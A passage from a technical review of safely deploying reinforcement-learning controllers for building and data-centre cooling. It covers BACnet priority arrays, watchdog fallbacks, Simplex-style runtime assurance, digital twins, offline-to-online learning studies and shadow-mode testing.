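Several people and programs may send different setpoints to the same chiller. BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment that ASHRAE maintains, settles such conflicts with a priority array. This is a set of 16 numbered slots attached to one point, such as a setpoint. Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, documentation from an automation company, lists the levels:

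| Level | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control, such as defrosting |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 16 | Default for commands that specify no level |
| 3, 4, 7 and 9 to 15 | Available for other uses |

Level 1 is the highest priority and 16 the lowest, a convention that ASHRAE (2024) clarified in an amendment to the standard. The equipment uses the value at the highest-priority level that isn't empty. A program releases its level by writing a null value there, and if all 16 levels are empty, the equipment uses a stored default. Manufacturers assign some of the levels that the standard leaves open. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* (2022) puts scheduling at 15 and a delay for heavy equipment at 7.

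Suppose the learned controller writes at level 10 and the rules at level 16:

| Time | Operator (8) | Learned controller (10) | Rules (16) | Setpoint in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05 | empty | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F |
| 14:10 | 44°F | 47°F | 45°F | 44°F |
| 14:15 | 44°F | 48°F | 45°F | 44°F |
| 15:30, operator writes null | empty | 48°F | 45°F | 48°F |
| 16:00, controller writes null | empty | empty | 45°F | 45°F |

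In this arrangement, the operator's override takes priority over the controller, which takes priority over the rules. But when the operator releases the override at 15:30, the setpoint immediately jumps by 4°F. A rate clamp on the controller's proposals doesn't prevent this, because they only moved from 47 to 48°F. The clamp has to limit changes relative to the setpoint in use.

If the controller wrote at level 16 instead, it would share a slot with the rules, and the most recent write would take effect. At level 8, it would share a slot with the operator and replace the 44°F at its next decision, five minutes after the operator entered it. At level 7, the operator could still enter 44°F, but the value would have no effect on the chiller.

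VOLTTRON's *BACnet Driver* has a setting that stops programs from writing above a chosen priority. The default is 8, which is the operator's level, so a program can still write there. The example configuration in the documentation uses 10, which leaves level 8 to the operator.

Some points have no priority array. On those, a new command overwrites the old value, as Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* explains. Releasing the command can't bring back the rules' setpoint, so the fallback has to write a new one. An engineer therefore has to check whether each point that the controller will command has a priority array.

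The array also can't detect that a controller has failed. If the remote link goes down at 14:05, nothing writes a null value to slot 10, so 47°F stays there and still takes priority over the rules. A program inside the building has to clear the slot when the watchdog timer expires. VOLTTRON's code reverts a point by writing a null value at the chosen priority.

### The designs that Google and Trane used

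Google let a learned controller operate the cooling of several of its data centres directly in 2018. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, list eight safety mechanisms:

- The controller estimates its uncertainty about each action and discards those with low confidence.
- Two layers of software verify each action, one in the cloud against limits that the operators defined, and one in the data centre against its own limits.
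- The cloud system and the plant communicate constantly.
- A monitor watches continuously for constraint violations.
- If the controller violates a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
- Transfers during such a switch are smooth, to prevent sudden changes.
- The usual rules and heuristics remain available as a backup.
- People can override the controller at any time, and their commands supersede its actions.

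Google also restricted the controller to a narrower operating range, accepting smaller savings. Gamble and Gao don't define the neutral state or report how often any of the mechanisms acted, so their list doesn't show what kept the data centres within their limits.

In the trials that DeepMind and Google later ran with Trane, the rules controlled the plant by default. The plant ignored the learned controller's recommendations until the BMS operator flipped a switch to enable AI control. AI control ended automatically if a constraint violation was excessive or if the controller failed to provide an action, which a bug or conflicting constraints could cause. If either side stopped AI control manually, Trane had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume.

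It makes sense that learned control is easier to stop than to start. A false alarm reduces energy savings, while an automatic restart could return the plant to a policy whose fault nobody has found. But if the rules take over in the most difficult hours, an evaluation that counts only the hours under learned control will make the policy look better than it is.

### When the rules can still recover the plant

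Falling back to rule-based control helps only if the rules can still keep the plant within its limits. The theory behind this comes from systems such as aircraft, where engineers use the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that chooses between them.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. A fast program that may contain bugs can rearrange a list but can't change the items in it. A simple checker then tests whether the list is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, a slow program that engineers have verified sorts the list, so the final list is always correct.

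Control is harder because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might take the system outside its stability margin and accept the rest. The Boeing 777, for example, has sophisticated flight control software, with simpler control laws from the older 747 as a backup. The new software should keep the aircraft within the range that the backup laws can handle.

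*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it meets all the limits, and recoverable if the backup controller, starting from that state, can keep the system within them from then on. A server room at 79°F is admissible under a limit of 80°F, but it may not be recoverable, because the room could warm past 80°F while the backup controller starts another chiller.

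Suppose the room warms by at most 0.2°F per minute, and the rules need 15 minutes to stop the warming. The room is then recoverable at temperature T if

T + 0.2 × 15 ≤ 80

which means that T must be at most 77°F. If the decision module checks only every five minutes, the room can warm by another degree between checks, so the handover should happen at 76°F. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues use the same kind of margin, equal to the largest possible change in one time step. They require a margin of several steps before the complex controller can resume. With two steps, it would resume only below 75°F, and at least ten minutes would pass before the next handover.

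In an invented example, the link to the remote server fails at 14:00 on a hot afternoon. The learned controller has been running one chiller to save energy, and its last command stays in effect. The load is 470 tons, and the chiller's capacity is 500 tons. At 14:10 a conference begins, the load rises above that capacity, and the server room starts to warm by 0.2°F per minute. Once the fallback rules take over, they start the second chiller. The room keeps warming for another 15 minutes, then cools by 0.1°F per minute.

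| Time | Watchdog set to 10 minutes | Watchdog set to 30 minutes | No watchdog, monitor set to 80°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 74°F | 74°F | 74°F |
| 14:10 | 74°F, handover | 74°F | 74°F |
| 14:25 | 77°F, peak | 77°F | 77°F |
| 14:30 | 76.5°F | 78°F, handover | 78°F |
| 14:40 | 75.5°F | 80°F | 80°F, handover |
| 14:45 | 75°F | 81°F, peak | 81°F |
| 14:55 | 74°F | 80°F | 83°F, peak |

With the 30-minute watchdog, the room is still within its 80°F limit when the rules take over, but they can no longer keep it there. It passes the limit ten minutes later, so a log that attributes each violation to the controller running at the time would attribute this one to the rules. If the plant relies on a monitor set to the limit itself, the room spends 45 minutes above 80°F. A local monitor set to 76°F would have switched control to the rules at 14:20, and the room would have peaked at 79°F.

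The early handover also depends on the rules' timers. If the 30-minute timer started from zero at 14:10, the second chiller would start at 14:40, and the room would reach 83°F.

The safe handover temperature changes with the state of the plant, so a fixed threshold chosen in spring may be wrong in August. If the second chiller is under repair, the fallback rules can't meet a cooling load above 500 tons, however early they take over. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* makes the general point that the safety of a switching rule depends on how accurately it describes the conditions from which the backup can recover.

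### Proof in advance or checks at run time

Owners usually trust a building's rules after years of use, but few could prove which states the rules can recover from. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two views. In one, engineers must thoroughly verify the backup controller, the monitor and the decision logic, while the other does not assume that the backup is safe.

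In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace proof in advance with checks during operation. They prove that the architecture itself is safe. In one case study, it prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally produced unsafe commands.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a check of this kind. The decision module computes which states the system could reach if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the backup then took over. If any of those states breaks a limit, the backup takes over immediately. For a building, this would mean simulating five minutes of the proposed setpoint followed by, say, an hour of the rules. The simulation would have to be accurate under both the setpoint and the rules.

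The guarantee also requires the decision module and the backup controller to run in every control cycle, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out. Both should therefore run inside the building. If the decision module runs on the remote server, a single broken connection cuts the building off from both the policy and the protection against it.

Shielding is a related method that blocks individual actions but otherwise leaves the learner in control. Engineers write safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "a chiller that has stopped stays off for two hours". An algorithm then builds a shield that enforces these requirements. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) reports that the shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works and that it improved learning in most experiments. The main drawback is the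 need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. Such a model is easy to provide for a two-hour timer but much harder for a room that warms up an hour after a bad decision.

### Testing commands in a digital twin

A digital twin, a simulation that engineers keep up to date with readings from the real plant, could supply the missing predictions. Zhang, Yan and colleagues propose one for data centres in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026). A collection of trained policies generates candidate commands, and the twin simulates each one under current or forecast conditions. If a command would break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest safe one. The software then selects the best candidate, which an expert can approve, change or replace with a more conservative strategy before any command reaches the plant.

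Replacing a command can make a policy perform worse, so Zhang and colleagues prefer to test whole policies in the twin beforehand and discard the unsafe ones. In their case study, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than a rule-based strategy and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C and its humidity between 30 and 60%.

However, the case study ran only in a digital twin of a real data centre. Zhang and colleagues used the twin both to train the policies and to check whether they were safe, so an error in the simulation could affect both steps. The calibration was accurate for the quantities they list, with average errors of 0.50% for the temperature of the returning chilled water and 1.86% for the plant's total power. They don't list errors for the temperature and humidity of the air entering the servers, which the limits cover.

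The approach is still promising because a physical model can fill gaps in the log. A live trial would have to show that the twin rejects commands that are actually dangerous. The twin would also have to be fast. Luo and colleagues' controller had one minute to make each decision, which is enough for a quick simulation but hardly enough for an expert to review every command.

### What can defeat several layers at once

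Safety layers protect a building best when they fail for different reasons. If the policy, the monitor and the operator's screen all rely on the same room sensor, and that sensor sticks at 74°F, none of them will detect that the room is overheating. A digital twin that recalibrates itself to the faulty reading may fail to detect it too.

Luo and colleagues' trials show how hard such errors are to recognise. The sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one in the supply pipe, where the water was limited to 45°F. The controller learned that it could set the chiller to 47°F, because the pipe sensor would then read 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it was one if the chiller's sensor was reading too high. But if the pipe sensor was reading too low, the water was really at 47°F, and a monitor using that sensor would have reported no violation.

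When only one chiller is running, the sensors at its outlet and in the supply pipe should read nearly the same temperature. Luo and colleagues used this comparison to find sensors that had drifted. If two sensors disagree, a third measurement is usually needed to tell which one is wrong. Luo and colleagues' system also filled short gaps in the data with earlier readings, which keeps the controller running but means that a check may use an old value.

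Suppose an operator enters 44°F for a conference and forgets to release it. The value stays at level 8 for weeks and outranks everything the learned controller writes. The building remains comfortable, and anyone who looks only at the controller's own records could credit the policy for it. BACnet can store the time of the last command at each priority level, as ASHRAE (2020) specifies in a correction to the standard, and the command's source, according to Elipse's *timeValue.valueSourceArray*. Software can use these records to list every override more than a day old. Releasing old overrides automatically is riskier, because one of them may be protecting a machine under repair.

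A fallback can also do harm by acting too often. If learned control ends at 76°F and resumes just below 76°F, the plant may switch back and forth all afternoon, and each switch can change the water temperature or the number of chillers running. A wider gap between the two thresholds reduces the switching. Requiring a person to restart learned control prevents it, but the building may then lose a weekend of savings after a false alarm on Friday evening.

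Limits that are too tight can have the same effect. Suppose humid weather triggers a maximum of 44°F for the chilled water while the setpoint is 47°F. If the controller can change the setpoint by only half a degree at a time, it can go no lower than 46.5°F, so no action meets both limits and the plant returns to its rules. Luo and colleagues encountered several cases where conflicting constraints left no allowed action. They also found that the rules sometimes took actions that the constraints forbade the learned controller to take. Many fallbacks may therefore reflect badly chosen limits instead of a bad policy. Luo and colleagues reasonably worked with Trane to relax such limits, but loosening limits makes a record of staying within them less meaningful.

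Hazards that nobody has written down are the hardest to guard against. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers can easily judge whether a particular situation is acceptable but struggle to list all the unacceptable ones in advance. The managers had never needed to state their limits so exactly. One constraint combined six measurements and manager-defined values in nested minimums and maximums. Even a list that detailed won't cover a case where a contractor has closed a valve on a cooling tower that the BMS still shows as available.

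An operator who knows about the valve can override the controller, but operators make mistakes too. Sha counts people among the components that nobody can verify, such as a patient using a pump to request painkillers after surgery. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. BACnet can protect equipment in a similar way. If the installer enforces minimum on and off times at level 6, an operator at level 8 can overrule the learned controller but can't switch a chiller on and off fast enough to damage it.

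## Simulation experiments: training offline, then learning online

In a simulated building, no operator overrides the learned controller and no watchdog returns control to the rule-based one, so if the rooms stay comfortable, either the learned controller kept them that way or the simulated weather was too easy to test it. Researchers can also let an untrained controller heat a building for three years, which no owner would allow, or test several controllers on the same summer.

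Most of these experiments use EnergyPlus, a program from the US Department of Energy that calculates how heat moves through a building and its equipment. Toolkits such as Sinergym and Energym connect building models to a learning program, which sends a setpoint and receives the resulting temperatures and power use. BOPTEST is a similar framework for comparing controllers on standard test buildings. In a typical experiment, one controller runs the simulated building and produces a log. A learner trains on that log, and the new policy runs the same simulated building.

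### Which logs are good enough

Wang and colleagues got the best results with CQL and found that about 100,000 moderately noisy rows from a good controller were enough. Their baseline was a rule-based controller from Energym, but they removed its night mode to match the learned controllers. Many real offices save energy by letting temperatures drift at night, so the savings in those offices could be smaller. They counted a violation whenever a temperature left a narrow band, 23 to 24°C in the mixed-use building and 21 to 23°C in the data centre. A violation rate of 35% therefore doesn't mean people were uncomfortable a third of the time.

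Their summary reports that violations fell by up to 28.5% and power use by up to 12.1%, but these figures come from different buildings. The 12.1% power saving is from the mixed-use building, where violations fell by 7 percentage points. The 28.5% fall in violations is from the data centre, where the share of time outside the band dropped from 30.9% to 2.4% but power use rose by 5%. Without a history of past readings, the data-centre controller was outside the band 4.1% of the time and used 7% less power than the rules. Including the history helped in the mixed-use building, but in the data centre the small further drop in violations arguably did not justify the extra power. All these controllers trained by interacting with the simulator, but policies that CQL learned from their logs performed similarly.

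The *B2RL* benchmark from Liu, Fu and colleagues shows what happens when the logged controller is worse. Averaged over its six simulated environments, on the scale from 0 (random) to 100 (expert), the scores are:

| Log comes from | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Expert controller | 100 | 88 |
| Half-trained controller | 60 | −9 |
| Random actions | 0 | −23 |

The random logs contain the most varied actions but gave the worst results, probably because a building under random control spends little time in the conditions a good controller would maintain, so the logs contain little data about them. The results were also erratic, with CQL scoring 94 from the random log in one environment and −97 in another.

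The two studies suggest that the best log comes from a competent controller that makes small random changes. Neither study simulated logs from a rule-based controller, which makes no random changes.

The benchmark's real logs come from university rooms and have between 170,000 and 260,000 rows, depending on the rooms included. Researchers can use the logs to train a policy but not to evaluate it, so Liu, Fu and colleagues had to run the algorithms in real rooms to compare them.

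### Practising in a model of the building

Another way to use a log is to train a model of the building and let the controller practise in it. Solinas, Macii and colleagues tried this in *An Online Reinforcement Learning Approach for HVAC Control* (2024), using hourly data from a rule-based heating controller in a building simulated in EnergyPlus. They trained a neural network to predict the next indoor temperature from the current one, the temperature and flow of the supply air, the outdoor temperature and whether anyone was in the building. Its error on test data fell to 0.34°C.

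A controller trained in this network then ran the EnergyPlus building for three months. Solinas and colleagues measured comfort by the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied, which ASHRAE considers acceptable below 20%. It was 19% under the rules and between 41% and 46% under the learned controller, depending on how much weight the controller gave to later rewards. The rules had often repeated the same combinations of temperature and airflow, so the network had little data for predicting the effects of other combinations. The network's low test error measured only how well it predicted the building under the old rules.

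When the controller was trained directly in EnergyPlus instead, 15% were dissatisfied and energy use fell by about two-thirds. But it was trained and tested on the same simulated building, and no real building will match its model so exactly.

*A Lightweight Calibrated Simulation Enabling Efficient Offline Learning for Optimal Control* (2023) describes a Google simulator that runs fast enough for training and uses simplified physics, which engineers calibrate to the building. The paper also warns that purely data-driven models often generalise poorly beyond their training data.

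*Counter-Dyna* (2026) keeps a learned model but tests it on actions outside its training data as well as on familiar ones. BOPTEST makes this test easy because it can calculate the true result of any action, whereas finding that result in a real building would require carrying out the action. With five weeks of training, the controllers had only minor comfort violations. One controller without a model had a lower average cost, but only because it failed to keep the rooms within their comfort limits.

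Naug and colleagues are more cautious and keep the controller close to decisions already in the log. They used 20 months of logs from a three-storey campus building to train networks that predict its heating and cooling energy. Their controller chooses the setpoint for the temperature of the air leaving the air handler and can change it by at most 2°F every half hour. Its reward compares its predicted energy use with that of the rule-based setpoint in the log. Each round of training used three months of data and the following week for testing, and the next round moved both periods forward by a week.

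Over 31 test weeks, retraining made a large difference:

| Energy saved compared with the rules | Retrained weekly | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Heating | 7.2% | −54.9% |

The fixed controller had last trained in warm weather. When the weather turned cold, it kept the supply air too cool, and the heating units in the rooms had to provide the missing heat. The retrained controller also chose badly when a cold spell began on October 12, but it retrained a day later and adapted. If the cold had arrived just after a retraining, the bad choices could have lasted almost a week.

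The controller can still move far from the rules under the limit of 2°F per step, since five steps in the same direction add up to 10°F. The reward does more to keep it close. Naug and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the rules may reduce savings, but they argue that a freer controller would exploit errors in the predictions.

That concern also applies to Naug and colleagues' own results. The new setpoints were never applied in the building, so the savings are the networks' predictions. The networks' typical half-hourly error was below 30% of average use in most weeks. Such errors partly cancel over a week, but only if the networks aren't systematically wrong about the new setpoints. Naug and colleagues also give no count of comfort violations. They judged comfort by how close the supply-air setpoint was to the average temperature occupants had requested, which doesn't show whether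 any room was too cold.

### Learning live, with and without a head start

Solinas and colleagues also tested a controller that learns while it runs the building. Before taking over, it trains on a year of the existing rule-based controller's actions and their consequences, updating its estimates as if it had chosen those actions itself. They call this imitation learning, although their method does not penalise departures from the rule-based controller's actions. After taking over, the new controller may therefore choose an action whose value it has overestimated, but the building's response then corrects the estimate.

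With offline training, energy use fell from the first day, but comfort was slightly worse than under the rules during the heating season, especially in the first month. Without it, comfort didn't match its level under the rules until the second year, and energy use came close to its level under the rules only in the third.

The reward may explain why energy use improved before comfort did. It penalizes the temperature rise multiplied by the airflow, and the controller sets both. The controller can learn that penalty without learning anything about the building, whereas comfort depends on how the building responds.

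Coraci, Brandi and colleagues (2024), in *An innovative heterogeneous transfer learning framework to enhance the scalability*, instead started with a controller trained in another building. The controller decides when to charge and discharge a tank of chilled water and how much cooling to deliver. It trained for 30 simulated summers in one office building, then moved to 20 others that also had solar panels and batteries. In each new building, a rule-based controller ran for the first week of June to supply local data. The learned controller ran for the rest of a 90-day summer, updating its policy every three days.

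This table compares the two head starts with the rules and with learning from scratch. The last row is an average over Coraci and colleagues' 20 buildings.

| Result | Rules | From scratch | With head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heating study, energy in first year | 20,056 kWh | 33,319 kWh | 13,033 kWh |
| Heating study, predicted dissatisfied in first year | 27% | 36% | 29% |
| Cooling study, average size of a temperature violation in first summer | 0.23°C | 0.35°C | 0.21°C |

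In the heating study, neither the rules nor the learned controllers could cool the building, so all three comfort figures were worse in summer. In the cooling study, the controller that learned from scratch produced larger violations than the rules in all 20 buildings, while the one with a head start did so in only two. The controller with a head start also cut electricity costs by 5% to 40% compared with the rules, though part of that saving probably depends on the storage tank, which lets a controller buy electricity when it is cheap.

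A controller trained on a simulation of each new building did better still, with an average violation of 0.15°C. But it needed at least 15 simulated summers to match the transferred controller, and most owners don't have an accurate simulation of their buildings.

These results support pre-training quite strongly because they agree across two kinds of equipment and two ways of pre-training. The evidence for pre-training on a building's own log is weaker, because only Solinas and colleagues did that, in one building. Coraci and colleagues transferred most of their controller's knowledge from another simulated building. *Enhancing HVAC Control Efficiency* also combines imitation with later RL, and cautions that imitation depends heavily on the quality of the demonstrations.

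### When the head start is lost

A pre-trained controller can still get worse once it starts learning live. Liu, Balaji and colleagues studied this in *Adaptive Policy Regularization for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning in HVAC Control* (2024), using logs from an actual rule-based controller. That controller raises or lowers the thermostat settings by one degree when a room leaves its seasonal comfort range, and uses fixed settings at night and on weekends. The tests simulated a five-zone building in hot, mixed and cool climates. Each reinforcement learning controller trained on these logs, then learned online for about a year.

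The simplest approach was to train with TD3+BC and then remove the imitation term when online learning began. Without that term, nothing kept the controller close to the logged behaviour, and its performance often collapsed.

Liu, Balaji and colleagues keep the imitation term and add one that encourages exploration. The new term makes the controller explore more when a moving average of its value estimates is high enough compared with an earlier one. Otherwise, the controller learns much as it did offline. They compared this method, WISMAQ, with AWAC, which favours actions that did better than expected, and with a method they label REDQ, which adjusts the strength of imitation as results come in.

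The scores below are averages over the three climates, on a scale where 100 matches an expert controller. The last two columns are relative to WISMAQ, and lower is better.

| Method | First five tests | Last five tests | Energy | Comfort penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WISMAQ | 76 | 99.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| REDQ | 69 | 75 | 2.89 | 5.27 |
| AWAC | 46 | 71 | 0.96 | 1.68 |
| Imitation term removed | 39 | 35 | 0.92 | 2.44 |

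The controller trained without the imitation term used the least energy, but its comfort penalty was more than twice WISMAQ's. The 32.9% improvement that Liu, Balaji and colleagues report is in WISMAQ's final score relative to REDQ's, not in energy use.

WISMAQ wasn't always the safest method at the start. In the mixed climate, its early score was 69, while REDQ scored 88 and AWAC 75. Each result averages only three runs, which varied widely. Still, WISMAQ was the most consistent by the end. When it started without a log, it failed to improve during the run, which again suggests that training on logged data first matters. The score tables compare the learning methods with each other but not with the rules that produced the log, so they don't show whether an owner would gain by replacing those rules.

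### How bad the first weeks are

None of these studies reports how often rooms leave their limits in the first days of online learning, which an owner would want to know. Solinas and colleagues report results by month, and Coraci and colleagues by season. Liu, Balaji and colleagues tested their controllers every 2,500 steps, or 26 days, so the first five tests span about four months. Wang and colleagues report results for a full year with a controller that had already finished training.

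An average over a long period can hide a bad start. Suppose temperature violations averaged 1.5°C in the first week and 0.1°C on the other 83 days of a summer. The seasonal average would be 0.21°C, the same as for Coraci and colleagues' pre-trained controllers. Their measure also captures only how far the temperature strayed when it left the 25 to 27°C range, so a controller that let it stray slightly but often could score better than one that let it stray further on a single afternoon.

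In one of their experiments, violations did fall over time. They gave the transferred controller a new goal of drawing no more than 0.5 kWh from the grid in any 15 minutes. It broke this limit 132 times in the first summer and 12 times in the second, out of 8,640 intervals each summer. A controller that had trained on a simulation of the same building broke it twice. Even with its earlier training, the transferred controller needed two summers to adapt to an unfamiliar limit. That delay may be acceptable for a limit on peak demand, but not for a limit on the temperature of a server room.

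The early period is also sensitive to technical choices. In the building that differed most from the original, Coraci and colleagues tried eight learning rates, which set how strongly each update changes the policy. The worst produced 54% more total temperature violation over the summer than the best. In simulation they could run all eight before choosing, but a building owner can't repeat the first summer to compare learning rates.

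A safety layer should reduce early violations, but Solinas, Coraci, Liu and their colleagues didn't compare the same learner with and without one. It would also slow learning, and a layer tight enough to make exploration harmless may leave the controller with little useful data. In the earlier example, comparing setpoints 2°F apart took 800 hours because their effect on power was only half the size of the normal fluctuations. If a safety layer allowed a difference of only 0.5°F, the effect would be a quarter as large, and measuring it with the same relative precision would take 16 times as long, or almost a year and a half at the same load.

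Even after training, a controller may not keep to its limits. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) compares two learning algorithms, SAC and PPO, with a rule-based controller in a simulated home. A violation occurs when any zone is below 20°C or above 26°C.

| Controller | Energy per year | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|
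| Rules | 8,330 kWh | 46.6% |
| SAC | 6,034 kWh | 37.8% |
| PPO | 8,126 kWh | 15.4% |

SAC saved 28% of the energy and PPO only 2%, but PPO kept the home comfortable far more of the time. Both beat the rule-based control, which was a low standard because it failed almost half the time. Even the best result violates the comfort limits for about 1,350 hours a year.

### Choosing setpoints or driving the equipment

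Another way to shorten the risky period is to give the controller an easier task. *Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* (2025) compares controllers that choose setpoints with controllers that drive the equipment directly. The tests used three learning algorithms and two simulated BOPTEST systems, one with a heat pump and one with air heating and cooling. The baseline was a conventional PI controller, which responds to the current temperature error and the error accumulated over time.

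The setpoint controllers needed 48% to 79% fewer training steps than direct control. If direct control took a year to learn, choosing setpoints would take two and a half to just over six months. This is probably because the existing local loop already controls the temperature, so the learner only has to learn which temperature to set. The commands to the equipment also varied 38% less over the 14-day test, which should reduce wear.

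Setpoint control reduced discomfort by more than 99% but raised energy costs by about 5%. Direct control reduced discomfort by more than 80% and raised costs by 2% to 3%. The electricity price was constant, so the controllers couldn't save money by shifting consumption to cheaper hours. The results support supervisory control because it shortens learning and leaves the local control loops in place, but they provide no evidence of energy savings.

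### What a simulator leaves out

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues argue that a digital twin lets engineers test a controller, and try to make it fail, before it can affect the plant. Such testing is better for rejecting controllers than for approving them. A controller that overheats a simulated office probably shouldn't run a real one, but one that passes may still fail under conditions the model leaves out.

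Researchers can widen those conditions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tests a trained controller in versions of a building with worse insulation than the controller had encountered before. Comfort violations averaged about 0.1°C in most versions and reached about 0.5°C in the worst. This is encouraging because insulation is hard to measure in an existing building. But the simulator can model poor insulation, so the test doesn't show how the controller would handle conditions that the simulator can't model.

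A basic simulation gives the controller the true chilled-water temperature, but in a real plant the sensor may be wrong. A controller trained only on correct readings may learn to run right at the limit, where a small sensor error causes a violation that doesn't appear in its own data.

The usual set-up also leaves out communication failures, because the simulator pauses until the controller sends its next action. If the controller takes ten minutes to respond, the simulated building doesn't warm up in the meantime. Engineers could simulate a lost connection by delaying or dropping commands, which would be a simple way to test a watchdog before installing it.

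Operators are harder to simulate. In EnergyPlus, an online learner collects the results of its own actions, but in a real building its data also includes actions by operators who overrode it. Operators would probably step in most often during the hottest or busiest hours, so the learner would have the least experience of its own decisions when those decisions matter most. A programmer can easily add a simulated operator who lowers the setpoint whenever a room reaches 78°F, but it is harder to add one who acts on memories of past events, such as last year's conference.

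A policy trained in simulation can run into trouble on real equipment if the model omits the equipment's weaknesses. Coraci and colleagues' original reward covers electricity costs and room temperature but doesn't penalise the wear from switching the chiller on and off. A policy that switched it every half hour could score well in such a simulation. In a real plant, a two-hour minimum between switches would block most of those commands, and the building would run on a sequence of actions that never occurred in training.

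## Shadow running and advice to operators

A policy that does well in a simulator may never have been tested with a stuck sensor or a late reading. Shadow mode exposes it to both while the existing controls keep running the building. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* places shadow mode after tests in simulators and digital twins, followed by a stage in which operators carry out the policy's advice, and then a limited live deployment.

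"Shadow mode" usually means that the learner's proposals never reach the equipment, but *Stepping Out of the Shadows* (2024) uses the term for a training method in which the learner takes control in a growing number of states.

### What a shadow run can test

Suppose a new policy runs in shadow mode at the example plant for 30 days and logs 8,640 proposals. Engineers can check whether each proposal arrives on time, how many break the fixed limits, and whether the policy proposes colder water when the load rises. They can also unplug the remote server to see whether the watchdog timer expires. If a sensor reports in Celsius but the policy uses Fahrenheit, the proposals will probably be clearly wrong within an hour, and no room will get warm as a result.

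Shadow running does not show what would happen if the policy's proposals were carried out. If the rules hold the chilled water at 45°F at 14:05 and the policy proposes 47°F, the readings at 14:10 are the result of 45°F. The policy receives those readings and proposes 47°F again. After a month, the log may contain thousands of proposals of 47°F and no readings that resulted from them. Engineers know the outcome only when the policy agrees with the rules, and then there is nothing to gain. Estimating any gain from the other proposals again means guessing about untried setpoints.

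Mistakes can't build up in shadow mode either. Under live control, a bad setpoint warms the rooms over an hour or two, and the policy then has to control a warm building. In shadow mode, the rules keep the building in its usual condition, so a policy that would slowly overheat it could look sensible in all 8,640 proposals.

A longer run doesn't solve this, because it only adds more rows from the old controller. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) shows how little such rows can help. It describes using a learned model to control the fans and water valves on a Google server floor. One version of the model was trained on a week of ordinary controller logs, and another on three hours in which the fans and valves moved at random within safe limits. The first version had 56 times as much training data, but it kept temperature and pressure close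 to target less often (in 77% of the data from its run, against 86%) and cost about 7% more to run when they were close to target. Each version ran for only about a day, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Engineers can catch some causal mistakes before a policy acts. Luo and colleagues took a logged state, changed one action in the model's input, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the change that engineers expected. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The team collected a few dozen such relationships and used the average error across them as the main criterion for deploying a new model. They accepted worse ordinary prediction scores to reduce this error, which seems right for a model that has to compare actions. But the expected values came from experts and historical data, so the test can't validate a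 strategy that nobody has tried.

### A hotel controller trained on a faulty surrogate

The hotel system that Ali and colleagues described in November 2026 is an unusually well-documented example of a controller that does not yet operate the equipment. Every five minutes it proposes a position, from 0 to 100% open, for the chilled-water valve in each cooling unit. This is a level below supervisory control, because the policy would replace the local loop that normally moves the valve. The software runs on a small computer in the hotel.

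The developers had no physics simulator and no permission to experiment, so for the first version they built a surrogate model of each unit from the building management system's log. Given a state and a valve position, the model found the seven most similar moments in the log and used the changes that followed them as its prediction. The developers trained the policy on these surrogate models.

The old controls open a valve when a room is hot, so open valves coincide with hot rooms in the log. On some units the surrogate reproduced that pattern instead of the cooling effect. On most, moving the valve had no effect on the simulated room. On 26 of 45 units, the surrogate's energy use fell as the valve opened, although the two rose together in the raw data. A policy trained on such a unit could learn to open the valve to save energy. In one training run the reward stayed flat for 600,000 steps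 because the surrogate didn't respond to the policy's actions.

A correction that forced energy use to rise with valve opening cut the error over six hours about six-fold. But Ali and colleagues found that every remedy that worked pulled the policy back towards the recorded data, where a surrogate is unnecessary, and they abandoned the approach. Before that, one unit's simulated comfort violations had fallen from 57.4% to 42.3%, with energy use at 90.2% of the historical level. Ali and colleagues rightly present these figures as describing only the simulator.

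### Learning every night from recorded data

The second version learns directly from recorded transitions (rows of state, action, reward and next state), without a surrogate. At 2 a.m. each day, it spends about 45 minutes making up to 10,000 updates to the policy, using a mix of the day's rows and older ones. A behaviour anchor holds the new policy close to the deployed one, and a calibration term like Cal-QL's keeps the value estimates realistic. The software then scores the new policy on data from Sundays that it kept out of training. A policy that passes can replace the old one between two decisions, and copying a file restores the old one.

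Ali and colleagues call recorded transitions the one teacher that is always correct about causality. This is true of a single row, which records what followed a command, but a log of many rows can still be confounded. Even a year of nightly learning during a shadow run would include no results of the policy's own proposals. Nightly learning looks much more promising once the policy controls some units, because the data will then include the policy's own mistakes.

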